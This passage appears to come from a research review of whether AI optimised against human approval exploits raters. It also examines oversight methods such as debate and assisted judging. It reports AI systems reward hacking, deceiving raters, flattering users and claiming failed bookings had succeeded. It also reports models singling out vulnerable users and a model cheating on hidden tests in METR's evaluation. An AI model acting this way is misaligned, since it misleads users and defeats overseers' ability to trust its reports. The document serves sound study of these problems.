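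Test scores correlated at 0.8 with real satisfaction. The version that did best in the test scored 61,099 there but only 986 with the real user, for whom the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about what happens in practice. The simulation does show how a test on fixed data can miss a failure that appears only once the algorithm starts to affect the people it serves.

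### Doesn't noise average out?

One objection is that machine learning copes well with bad labels. Neural networks have learned to recognise handwritten digits well from data with 20 random labels for every correct one. By this argument, a few mistaken ratings should make a system slightly worse but not dangerous.

The digit result depends on the errors being random. If the 20 random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, each digit gets two. The one correct label brings the correct digit's total to three out of 21, while every other digit has two. With enough examples, the network can learn to give the correct answer because it is the most common label.

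A systematic error makes a wrong answer the most common one. In parts of Europe, people write the digit 1 with a long upstroke, and raters elsewhere may take it for a 7. If 60 per cent of them do, a network trained to predict their labels will learn to classify it as a 7.

The objection still holds for ordinary use. If one digit in 100 is a 1 that the network misreads as a 7, its accuracy falls by only about one percentage point. But if someone uses the network's output as a target, a program searching for easy ways to draw a convincing "7" might produce the misread 1 every time, and the error rate would rise from 1 per cent to 100 per cent.

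A better version of the objection is that today's language models acquire most of their concepts from human writing before any rater scores them, and later training may be too light to replace "protects the diamond" with "looks good to the rater". This could well reduce the problem. But human writing also contains a great deal about how people are fooled and flattered, so learning from it could also help a system exploit its raters. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

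### When there is no mistake to exploit

Indeterminate cases are harder to explain this way, because the rater gets no fact wrong. Charlie Steiner had warned ARC's researchers that optimisation might tend towards cases where the details of a human definition matter. But the equations above all compare a rating with a true value. An indeterminate case has no true value until someone decides what the concept should cover, so Goodhart's law does not strictly apply before then.

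Selection depends only on which plans score well and how common they are. Suppose that 1 plan in 10,000 replaces the diamond's atoms one by one, and 1 in 1,000,000 keeps the original diamond safe. If the owner knows about the replacement and still counts the stone as the same diamond, 99 per cent of the plans she approves will be replacements. Almost every outcome then depends on whether a replaced stone is the same diamond, a question she might never have had to consider in ordinary life.

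Optimisation can also make borderline cases more common by favouring options that only just satisfy a concept. The two raters who disagreed about 100 of the 1,000 seats between a dining chair and a stool would rarely notice their disagreement in a furniture shop, where few seats fall in that range. But if lower backs cost less, a manufacturer looking for the cheapest seat that counts as a chair will make the 600th seat when the first rater is the judge and the 500th when the second is. The second rater would reject the 600th seat, although neither rater has misjudged the height of its backrest.

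Whether this exploits the owner depends on what she would say if she understood how the plan had been chosen. She may be happy with the replaced diamond, in which case she has lost nothing. But if her answer depends on how the question is worded, a system that controls the wording can get whichever verdict earns it a higher score, without deceiving anyone about the facts. People in different countries gave different answers about John's rowboat, which suggests that a system could do the same by choosing whom to ask.

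If the system tells the owner honestly what each plan would do, she can reject plans that protect the diamond by only some of the criteria she might care about and insist on one that meets them all. At the rates above, she would need to consider about a million plans to expect to find one, instead of about 10,000 for a plan that meets only some. This rule would not exclude fakes, because a good fake appears to meet every criterion.

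## Has optimisation against human judgement been seen to exploit it?

The best-known early example comes from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI agents by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared on video to be holding the object.

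The raters knew what grasping was, but the flat image did not show them how far the hand was from the object. A view from the side would have exposed the trick. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. OpenAI gave no figures for how often the robot used the trick, so the example shows that such tricks can arise but not how common they are.

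Training on human approval often worked well in the same project. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. In a driving game, agents trained on people's choices did better than agents trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

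One failure in these experiments came from the reward model, which had learned only part of what people wanted, and not from the raters. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points at Pong without trying to score any, so the rallies went on indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons during training helped here, but it would not have exposed the grasping trick.

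### When a model stands in for the rater

Measuring over-optimisation precisely takes more human ratings than researchers can easily afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a paper from OpenAI, therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models and scored those answers with the gold model.

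The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the researchers found that the improvement in the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original system, and α and β depend on the reward model. The improvement peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the best results came from choosing among 100 answers, for example, the formula implies that choosing among about 5 million would be no better than taking the first. The researchers chose the formula after testing up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

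More data made the reward models harder to exploit, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of data more closely. They used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable improvement grew roughly as

√min(log M, K),

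where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. By this formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on improvement by only about a third. Allowing a larger KL divergence without collecting more comparisons eventually stops helping and risks over-optimisation.

In both studies, the gold judge is right by definition, so the curves cannot show whether it has weaknesses. To find that out, researchers need real people and questions with known answers.

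### Did training make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training without saying which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

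The language models barely improved at either task, but people approved of their work more often:

| Task and what the model was trained to satisfy | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages: a reward model based on ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages: a reward model based on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
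| Programs: the two simplest tests for each problem | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. One evaluator cited a made-up statistic as the reason for agreeing. Some faulty programs were harder to read but passed every test evaluators wrote for them. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they did not seem to be trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models made fewer mistakes, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

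The evaluators' job was difficult because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people would need at least a quarter of an hour to read. For the programs, the training signal was a stand-in for human approval. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing two. This signal had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation among the verdicts themselves.

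Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs might account for much of the evidence. They thought the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

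This criticism is mainly about the training, so the experiment may still show that people under time pressure accept polished wrong answers, but it is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models produce them. A null result from one corrected experiment does not settle whether it does, especially for more capable models.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48 per cent. On questions testing political neutrality, vague, evasive wording became about 9.8 per cent more common and empty rhetoric about 6.1 per cent more common. Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, rose by 4.1 per cent. These figures describe the language of the answers, so they do not establish that readers formed false beliefs.

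### Why a small preference for agreement matters

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. A reward model can learn this bias, and training can then amplify it.

Suppose people choose an agreeable answer over an equally good but franker one 60 per cent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that gives the agreeable answer a lead of ln 1.5, or about 0.41 points. If developers subtract β times the KL divergence from the reward, the best possible system under that rule multiplies the original odds of the agreeable answer by

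e^(0.41/β).

If the original system gave the two answers equally often and β is 1, the trained system will give the agreeable answer 60 per cent of the time, the same rate at which people prefer it. If β is 0.1, it will give that answer about 98 per cent of the time. A mild preference in the data can therefore make the system agreeable almost every time, even though no rater wanted that.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds that poor working conditions could affect many raters in the same way. The raters would then agree with one another, so a developer who checked only their agreement would not notice the bias.

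### Users who can be won over

Developers can also train a system on feedback from its users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with users simulated by other language models. These users gave a thumbs up or down after conversations involving therapy, travel booking, advice about a risky choice, or politics. The researchers repeatedly retrained a model that already had safety training on this feedback.

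Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways of earning approval. When a booking failed, the user saw only what the model said about it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, some users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, and the model learned to give it. Other models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern.

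The most worrying result came from an experiment in which only 2 per cent of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved well with almost everyone else. Average scores are poor at revealing this, because 98 per cent of conversations would look fine even if the model failed every one of those users. An auditor who read 50 conversations at random would then have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no failures. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored no worse than before.

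The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but sometimes improved the safety scores. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage people from booking at all.

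No real person took part in the training, and the researchers had set up the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows how training can respond to such users, but not how many real users are like them. Williams and colleagues cited the experiments by Wen and colleagues as evidence that real people can be misled similarly, but a review by Chandna and colleagues weakens that support. Carroll is an author of both the simulated-user study and the review. Paid raters should be harder to target individually, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer.

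### The GPT-4o update

A few months later, a real example appeared in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

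OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said, in an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

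Neither OpenAI's usual evaluations nor its small user tests had detected the model's sycophancy, according to The Decoder. Some experts had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI released the update because the test results were positive. If users like flattery, a system trained on their approval will tend to do well when other users test it, so more tests of the same kind would mostly have given the same misleading result. The experts' concerns were better evidence, though OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to back them up.

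This is the clearest case here of real people's approval contributing to a system that its developer then judged worse. It does not show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data mattered, because OpenAI changed several things at once and ChatGPT's memory feature strengthened the effect. The public explanation also comes from OpenAI.

Later measurements suggest that sycophancy does not fall steadily as models improve. For *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) collected 8,830 answers from eight versions of Google's Gemini between October 2025 and January 2026. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 (neutral or appropriately critical) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement with something false or harmful). Without special instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 for the second-generation models to 2.64 for the 2.5 generation, then fell in the third. The models were most sycophantic when users demanded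 praise for their intelligence, averaging 3.27. A direct instruction to correct false claims reduced this to 1.28.

These scores are weak evidence about how the models compare. Keough's main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models tested and had the best score. Five people checked some of the ratings, but one was Keough and three were relatives. The study also measured finished models, so it cannot show what part training on human approval played in their behaviour.

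### When the evaluator must decide what counts as success

An evaluator can know what a system did and still have to decide how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

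METR classed a run as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task did not allow. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests. In another, it found hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The estimated time horizon depended on what METR did with those runs:

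| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Far beyond the suite's reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of a certain length. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 67 per cent if the evaluator excludes the cheating runs. Tasks of that length are therefore beyond the model's 50 per cent horizon under the first rule but within it under the other two.

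METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. They all depend on catching the cheating and deciding how to treat it, and METR thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second confidence interval is so wide. The third estimate is much longer than any task in the set. METR judged from other test results and the general trend in AI progress that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

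The scoring rules measure slightly different things. Someone who wants to hire the model for honest work may reasonably count cheating as failure, while someone worried about what it could achieve by any available means may want to count at least some cheating as success. METR could not use its definition of cheating to decide whether "able to do the task" should mean able to do it honestly or able to do it by any means.

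Some of the uncertainty is factual, though. A model that cheats on a task might also be able to solve it honestly, and METR could learn more by closing the loophole and running the task again. If the model then succeeded, even the first evaluator would have reason to raise the estimate of its ability. METR was also measuring a finished model that nobody had trained to win METR's approval. The case shows that an estimate of ability can depend heavily on an unsettled category, but it is not evidence that optimisation leads models to exploit such categories.

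### What went wrong in each case

One way to sort these cases is to ask what would change the rater's verdict. If a missing fact would change it, the rater lacked information. If the rater knows the facts but still favours flattery, the rater is biased. If no further fact would settle the verdict, the case is indeterminate.

| Case | Whose approval the system was trained on | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
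| Robot hand (OpenAI) | People watching video | Lack of information |
| Over-optimisation curves (Aouad and colleagues, and the earlier OpenAI work) | A reward model imitating another model | An inaccurate copy of the judge |
| Passages and programs (Wen and colleagues) | Reward models based on people's ratings, or simple tests | Too little time to check, and perhaps a bias towards confident arguments |
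| Failed bookings (Williams and colleagues) | Simulated users | Lack of information |
| Therapy and politics (Williams and colleagues) | Simulated users | Bias |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | ChatGPT users, among other signals | Bias, and little information about long-term effects |
| Time horizon (METR) | Not trained on METR's approval | A category that did not settle the score |

The evidence for the first two kinds of failure is fairly good, although the best-controlled experiments used simulated judges and the most detailed human study is disputed. Steiner's argument about the diamond depends on the third kind, and the only example of it here is METR's case, which fits only partly.

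Separate evidence suggests that some human labels are unsettled before any optimisation begins. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the raters with the most inconsistent answers from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A system trained on such data could learn a different standard depending on which raters the developer kept. But inconsistent answers can also come from carelessness or from having no real opinion, so the reversals do not necessarily mean that the concept of harm leaves the answer open for these prompts.

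### An experiment on a borderline concept

Researchers could test the third kind of failure directly with a case like John's rowboat. Suppose a museum asks an AI system for the cheapest way to restore an old boat, on condition that it remains the same boat. The plans differ in how much of the original wood they keep, and replacing planks costs less than repairing them. Researchers could describe each plan fully to a group of raters, check that they understood it and let them mark every answer they found reasonable. This would identify the plans that remain disputed when everyone knows the facts.

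The researchers would then form two panels, one of people who think a boat stays the same boat when someone gradually replaces its planks, and one of people who think it must keep its original wood. The system would propose 1, 4, 16 or 64 plans and choose the cheapest that the first panel approved. The second panel would then judge the chosen plan.

If optimisation tends to select borderline cases, the panels should disagree about the chosen plan more often as the number of proposals grows. Suppose that the first panel approves, and the second rejects, 2 per cent of the system's proposals, and that these are always cheaper than the other approved plans. The system would choose a disputed plan about 28 per cent of the time from 16 proposals, and about 73 per cent of the time from 64. The researchers could repeat the search with old and new planks at the same price. A similar rise in disagreement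 would suggest that something other than the cheaper wood was responsible.

The result is uncertain, because people might become cautious about unusual plans and reject them. The researchers would also need to tell the first panel how the system had chosen its plan and ask them to judge it again. If the panel changed their minds because they had overlooked something, the system would have exploited an ordinary mistake. Steiner's argument would gain support if the first panel understood the plan and still approved it, while the second panel understood it equally well and still said the museum had lost its boat.

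## Can human judgement be strengthened or corrected enough to serve?

Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI systems. People's judgements are biased and shift with context, and their values differ and conflict. They can pay attention to only so much work. They also have trouble reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and often lack the expertise to verify an answer. Most proposed repairs address only one or two of these bottlenecks. For example, an assistant who points out a flaw in a proof makes up for a rater's missing expertise, but can't resolve a disagreement among raters who want different things.

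### Debate and decomposition

"Scalable oversight" refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One such method, decomposition, splits a hard question into easier ones. For example, many people who couldn't judge a whole 200-page safety report could tell whether one table in it supports a particular sentence.

Debate uses a second AI to find the part of an answer worth checking. One AI defends the answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides who has won. Suppose a report has ten chapters of ten sections, each making ten claims, and its conclusion needs all 1,000 claims to be true. The attacker picks the chapter that seems weakest, then a section, then a claim, and the judge has to settle only that claim. A good attacker can lead the judge to a false claim if, and only if, the report contains one. Debate therefore depends on the judge getting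 that last claim right.

Early experiments gave some support to debate. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) summarises several in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI. But the researchers had randomly assigned the single AI to argue for the right or the wrong answer, so a judge who always believed it would have been right half the time. Real AI advisers are usually right more often than that, which makes them harder to improve on.

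A judge can also reject a bad answer for the wrong reason. She might reject a flawed proof because she dislikes its third step when the error is in the seventh, and next time she might check only the third step. *FindTheFlaws* provides solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors, which researchers can use to test whether a judge has found the actual flaw.

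### A procedure that tolerates human error

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks what a debate would need if its judges were predictably wrong about some things. He treats the human as an oracle, H, which a procedure can consult without knowing how it reaches its answers:

H: X → ΔY.

Here X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. H gives a distribution because the same person may answer differently on different days. A larger procedure, M, consults H many times. Running M in full would be impractical, so debate skips most of its steps. The goal is to show that M(H), the whole procedure with real people in it, is safe.

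On this formulation, people can make mistakes as long as the procedure still works despite them. M can ask a question repeatedly to reduce random noise. Where people are systematically wrong, M has to reach its conclusion through other questions. Irving thinks this is a demanding requirement for M, so he also assumes that the human, H, is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some distribution μ, though nobody knows which ones.

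He then changes the rules of debate to allow for those errors. Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of μ and replace the human answers to them with anything he likes. If Alice and Bob can reason without limit, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such set of errors.

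Some claims pass this test easily. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob can rewrite 100 answers. Alice claims that at least 90 per cent of an encyclopaedia's 10,000 entries are accurate, and people judge 95 per cent of them accurate. Bob can lower that figure only to 94 per cent, so Alice wins. But if she claims that a bridge is safe, and her argument needs 20 particular human answers to be right, Bob can defeat it by rewriting one. She would need so many separate arguments that 100 rewritten answers could not defeat them all.

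In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai, who has long written about AI alignment, asked which questions have arguments this robust. His pessimistic analogy was a debate about one particular computer program, with an oracle that can determine whether any program will eventually stop. Bob could rewrite every answer relevant to that program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers. Alice would have very little chance unless she could prove the result herself.

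Dai asked whether Bob chooses his set after seeing the question under debate, which he does in the more detailed protocol in Irving's post. The analogy therefore seems to apply to any claim that depends on a narrow group of judgements, and "this diamond is safe" looks much more like the bridge than the encyclopaedia. Irving did not address the analogy in his reply.

Dai also asked how anyone could set ε. Many of the questions people would have to answer have no independent source of correct answers, so an experiment cannot simply count mistakes. Irving offered two partial solutions. Developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on larger teams of experts with more time, and compare them with ordinary answers. This also requires knowing μ, which he called hard. Otherwise, developers can increase ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then reduce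 it slightly. Irving admitted this "isn't amazing".

The first method misses any mistake that the experts share with everyone else. The second measures how much error the procedure can allow for and still make progress, which may be less than people actually make. If progress stops when the procedure allows for 3 per cent error, a developer might choose 2 per cent, but the protocol would offer no guarantee if people were wrong 5 per cent of the time.

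The choice of μ matters just as much. Suppose people are wrong about only 50 of the 10,000 questions they normally meet, or half a per cent. If skilled debaters learn to steer every argument towards those 50, the judge could be wrong in every debate even though the assumption about ordinary questions is true. A developer could observe which questions trained debaters actually raise and define μ by those. But those questions might be very strange, and people's error rate on everyday questions would be a poor guide to their error rate on these.

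Bob's set of questions would also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the question is posed. The developer can ask Cliff whether to reject the human answer to any other question, resetting him each time so that earlier replies can't influence later ones. The developer can also check that Cliff doesn't reject too many answers by trying him on a sample from μ. But Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving is not sure how to avoid this.

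### What happened when raters had help

The theory leaves open how well people judge with an AI's help. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult multiple-choice questions more accurately than people or the model did alone. Even this very simple assistance seemed to help.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On a test of factual knowledge, people whose final answer was correct had sent an average of 4.5 messages per question, compared with 5.6 for those whose final answer was wrong. Accuracy was highest when people had sent no messages. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern doesn't suggest that people reached the truth by questioning the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise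 accepted the model's.

That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person doesn't catch any of the model's mistakes. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100, and the model is right 70 per cent of the time on any kind of question. If she answers those 40 herself and copies the model's answers to the rest, she gets 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82 right. On 100 questions where she knows nothing, she gets 70, the same as the model. Scalable oversight is meant for questions like these, where she adds nothing to the model's score. This explanation doesn't account for all of Bowman's group's results, because a second test, on stories too long to read in the time allowed, showed no link between the length of a conversation and accuracy.

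In the first of two experiments, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people hard questions with two possible answers and let them consult GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, while people who consulted it were right 69 per cent of the time. A second group also read arguments that a model had written for both answers. They scored 73 per cent, which was not clearly different from the model's own score.

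The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing it was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

People with the guidance were right 73 per cent of the time and people without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4's own answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so both groups did no better with their research than they would have by copying GPT-4.

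The research questions GPT-4 suggested were poor guidance. For each of its wrong answers, a subject expert reviewed the six questions and on average thought only 39 per cent of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. When people found nothing to contradict an answer, they also tended to treat that as confirmation. On average, their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right.

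Such a rise can be reasonable in a single case. Suppose an answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and research exposes a fifth of wrong answers but never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds nothing wrong should raise her confidence to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or about 79 per cent. But across 100 wrong answers, her confidence would fall to zero in 20 cases and rise to 79 per cent in 80, so the average would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. An average rise for wrong answers therefore suggests that people gave too much weight to what they found. The experiment included only 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, so a few with unusually misleading sources could have produced some of the effect.

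Neither experiment tested a debate over several rounds, and Recchia and colleagues say that their results reveal little about how promising scalable oversight is in general. For future tests, they set a more demanding baseline that an oversight method should beat, which is simply showing the judge the answer of a strong model that has chosen its own side. They knew of no publicly reported test in which any method had beaten this baseline with human judges and a leading model.

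### Ten papers and one assumption

Judges may eventually have to assess whole bodies of AI-written research, including research on whether the next AI system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such work could pass extensive human checks and still be catastrophically wrong, even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that AI agents make mistakes that people don't expect. An agent testing whether a model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden aim) might name the test file `scheming_test.py`. The model could then learn the test's purpose from the file name, which a reviewer might never think to check.

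A safety assessment can also be wrong when every piece of research behind it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each providing evidence that a new system isn't scheming, which all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose the reader starts out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them bring the odds down to 1 in 1,024, a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that after reading them she still sees a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers tell her nothing and the probability of scheming remains 50 per cent. The overall probability is then

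0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

which is about 50 times higher. A hundred more papers based on the same theory could not bring it below 5 per cent.

This is awkward for debate, which works best on deductive arguments, where a single false step defeats the conclusion. In the example, each paper is accurate, and the mistake comes from treating them as independent. An attacker could point to the shared theory, but the judge would still have to decide how likely it was to be false. If she put that probability at 2 per cent instead of 10, the estimated risk of scheming would be about 1 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing protocol has a satisfactory way to combine uncertain and correlated answers.

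Decomposition also leaves some judgement to people. Part of a safety assessment might require judging how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about an ordinary one, and experts could reasonably disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition is still useful if people can judge the parts better than the whole, but it is an open question whether people can do so for this kind of research. Bowkis and colleagues expect less from choosing better judges, designing clearer interfaces or using structured group deliberation, because they think these would not remove the limits of human judgement.

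They also suggest reducing the number of results that people have to combine. An AI agent could periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it showed. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would measure how much of the original research they had preserved. Reviewers would have less to read, but a mistake in the original conclusions could go undetected, since the second agent would be scored on how well its predictions matched them.

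### Working out what the rater believed

Irving's ε stands for mistakes in unknown places, but some human mistakes are predictable. In another comment on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley argued for a much richer theory of error. People judge worse when they are tired, rushed, stressed or being flattered, and flattery pushes their answers in a particular direction. If a developer knows why a rating is wrong, she may be able to correct it afterwards without improving the rater.

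Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to do this by modelling what the rater believes an AI system has done. A rater who praises a program with a hidden security flaw probably doesn't like security flaws. She thinks there isn't one. In a simple version of the idea, let f(x) list the features that an output x really has, b(x) the features she believes it has, and w how much she values each. Then

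rating of x = w · b(x), and true value of x = w · f(x).

The developer sees the ratings, models the beliefs and works out w. Suppose someone rates three programs, all of which do their job:

| Program | Security flaw | What the rater believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | It works and has no flaw | 10 |
| B | Hidden | It works and has no flaw | 10 |
| C | Obvious | It works but has a flaw | 2 |

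The developer infers from A that a working program is worth 10 to the rater, and from C that a flaw reduces that value by 8. B is therefore worth 2, although the rater gave it 10. Training a system on these corrected values would not reward hidden flaws more than obvious ones.

Without program C, the rater would never have believed she was looking at a flaw, so her ratings would fit any penalty for one, whether 0, 8 or 1,000. In general, w remains ambiguous if it can change without altering any of her ratings. That ambiguity is harmless if such changes also leave every true value the same, but here they change the true value of B.

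Nobody is likely to have an exact model of a rater's beliefs, so Lang and Forré introduce a weaker requirement, which they call belief model covering. One model covers another if, whatever the rater values, some set of weights in the first gives the same ratings and the same true values as the second. Suppose the rater thinks only of "security flaws", while the developer's model distinguishes exposed passwords from missing input checks. The developer's model covers the rater's because it can give both kinds of flaw the same weight. The developer does not need to know that the rater treats them alike. If all the sets of weights that fit the ratings in the covering model give the same true values, those values are correct.

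But a larger model usually needs more ratings. If C's obvious flaw is an exposed password and B's hidden flaw is a missing input check, the three ratings show how much the rater marks down an exposed password but not how much they would mark down a missing check. The developer would need a fourth program in which the rater could plainly see a missing check. A model detailed enough to cover any possible rater might need an example of every kind of failure, including kinds that no human can recognise.

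Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large pretrained AI models to imitate what raters believe, a preliminary proposal they have not tested. Such a model would have to represent both the real flaw and the rater's failure to see it. It would also have to represent the flaw as something the rater would call a flaw, which requires part of the translation Christiano was looking for.

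A mistaken belief model could also do damage. If the rater noticed the flaw in program B and thought it trivial, a developer who assumed she had missed it would overrule an informed judgement. A simple check is to show her the flaw and ask again. When nobody can explain the flaw to her, the developer has to rely on the belief model.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A developer can sometimes check an AI system's work without human raters. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. How elegant or confident a proof sounds has no effect on the result. If the kernel works correctly and the starting assumptions are consistent, even a search through a billion candidate proofs will not find one that gets a false statement accepted. When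 a human judges the arguments instead, a longer search gives an AI system more chances to find one that fools the judge.

Bowkis and colleagues list convincing but false mathematical proofs among the errors AI models already make. A proof assistant's kernel would reject a formal version of any such proof, but a mathematician still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what she meant to prove.

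A small slip in formalising a statement can change its meaning completely. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalising it leaves out the word "two", it becomes easy to prove, because every even number is a sum of 2s. The kernel would correctly accept an AI system's proof of this altered statement, but the proof wouldn't establish what people intended.

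This is still a large improvement, because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. A mathematician can read the statement carefully, test it on simple cases and compare it with what she meant. She also has to check the definitions it uses, which may be longer than the statement.

The same problem arises in software verification, where searching for simple solutions can make it worse. Suppose someone specifies that a sorting program must always return a list in increasing order, but forgets to require that the list contain the original items. The simplest program that meets this specification returns an empty list every time, and an AI system rewarded for short, verified programs could easily find it. The mistake here is that the specification left out something its author wanted, not that anyone misjudged a particular program.

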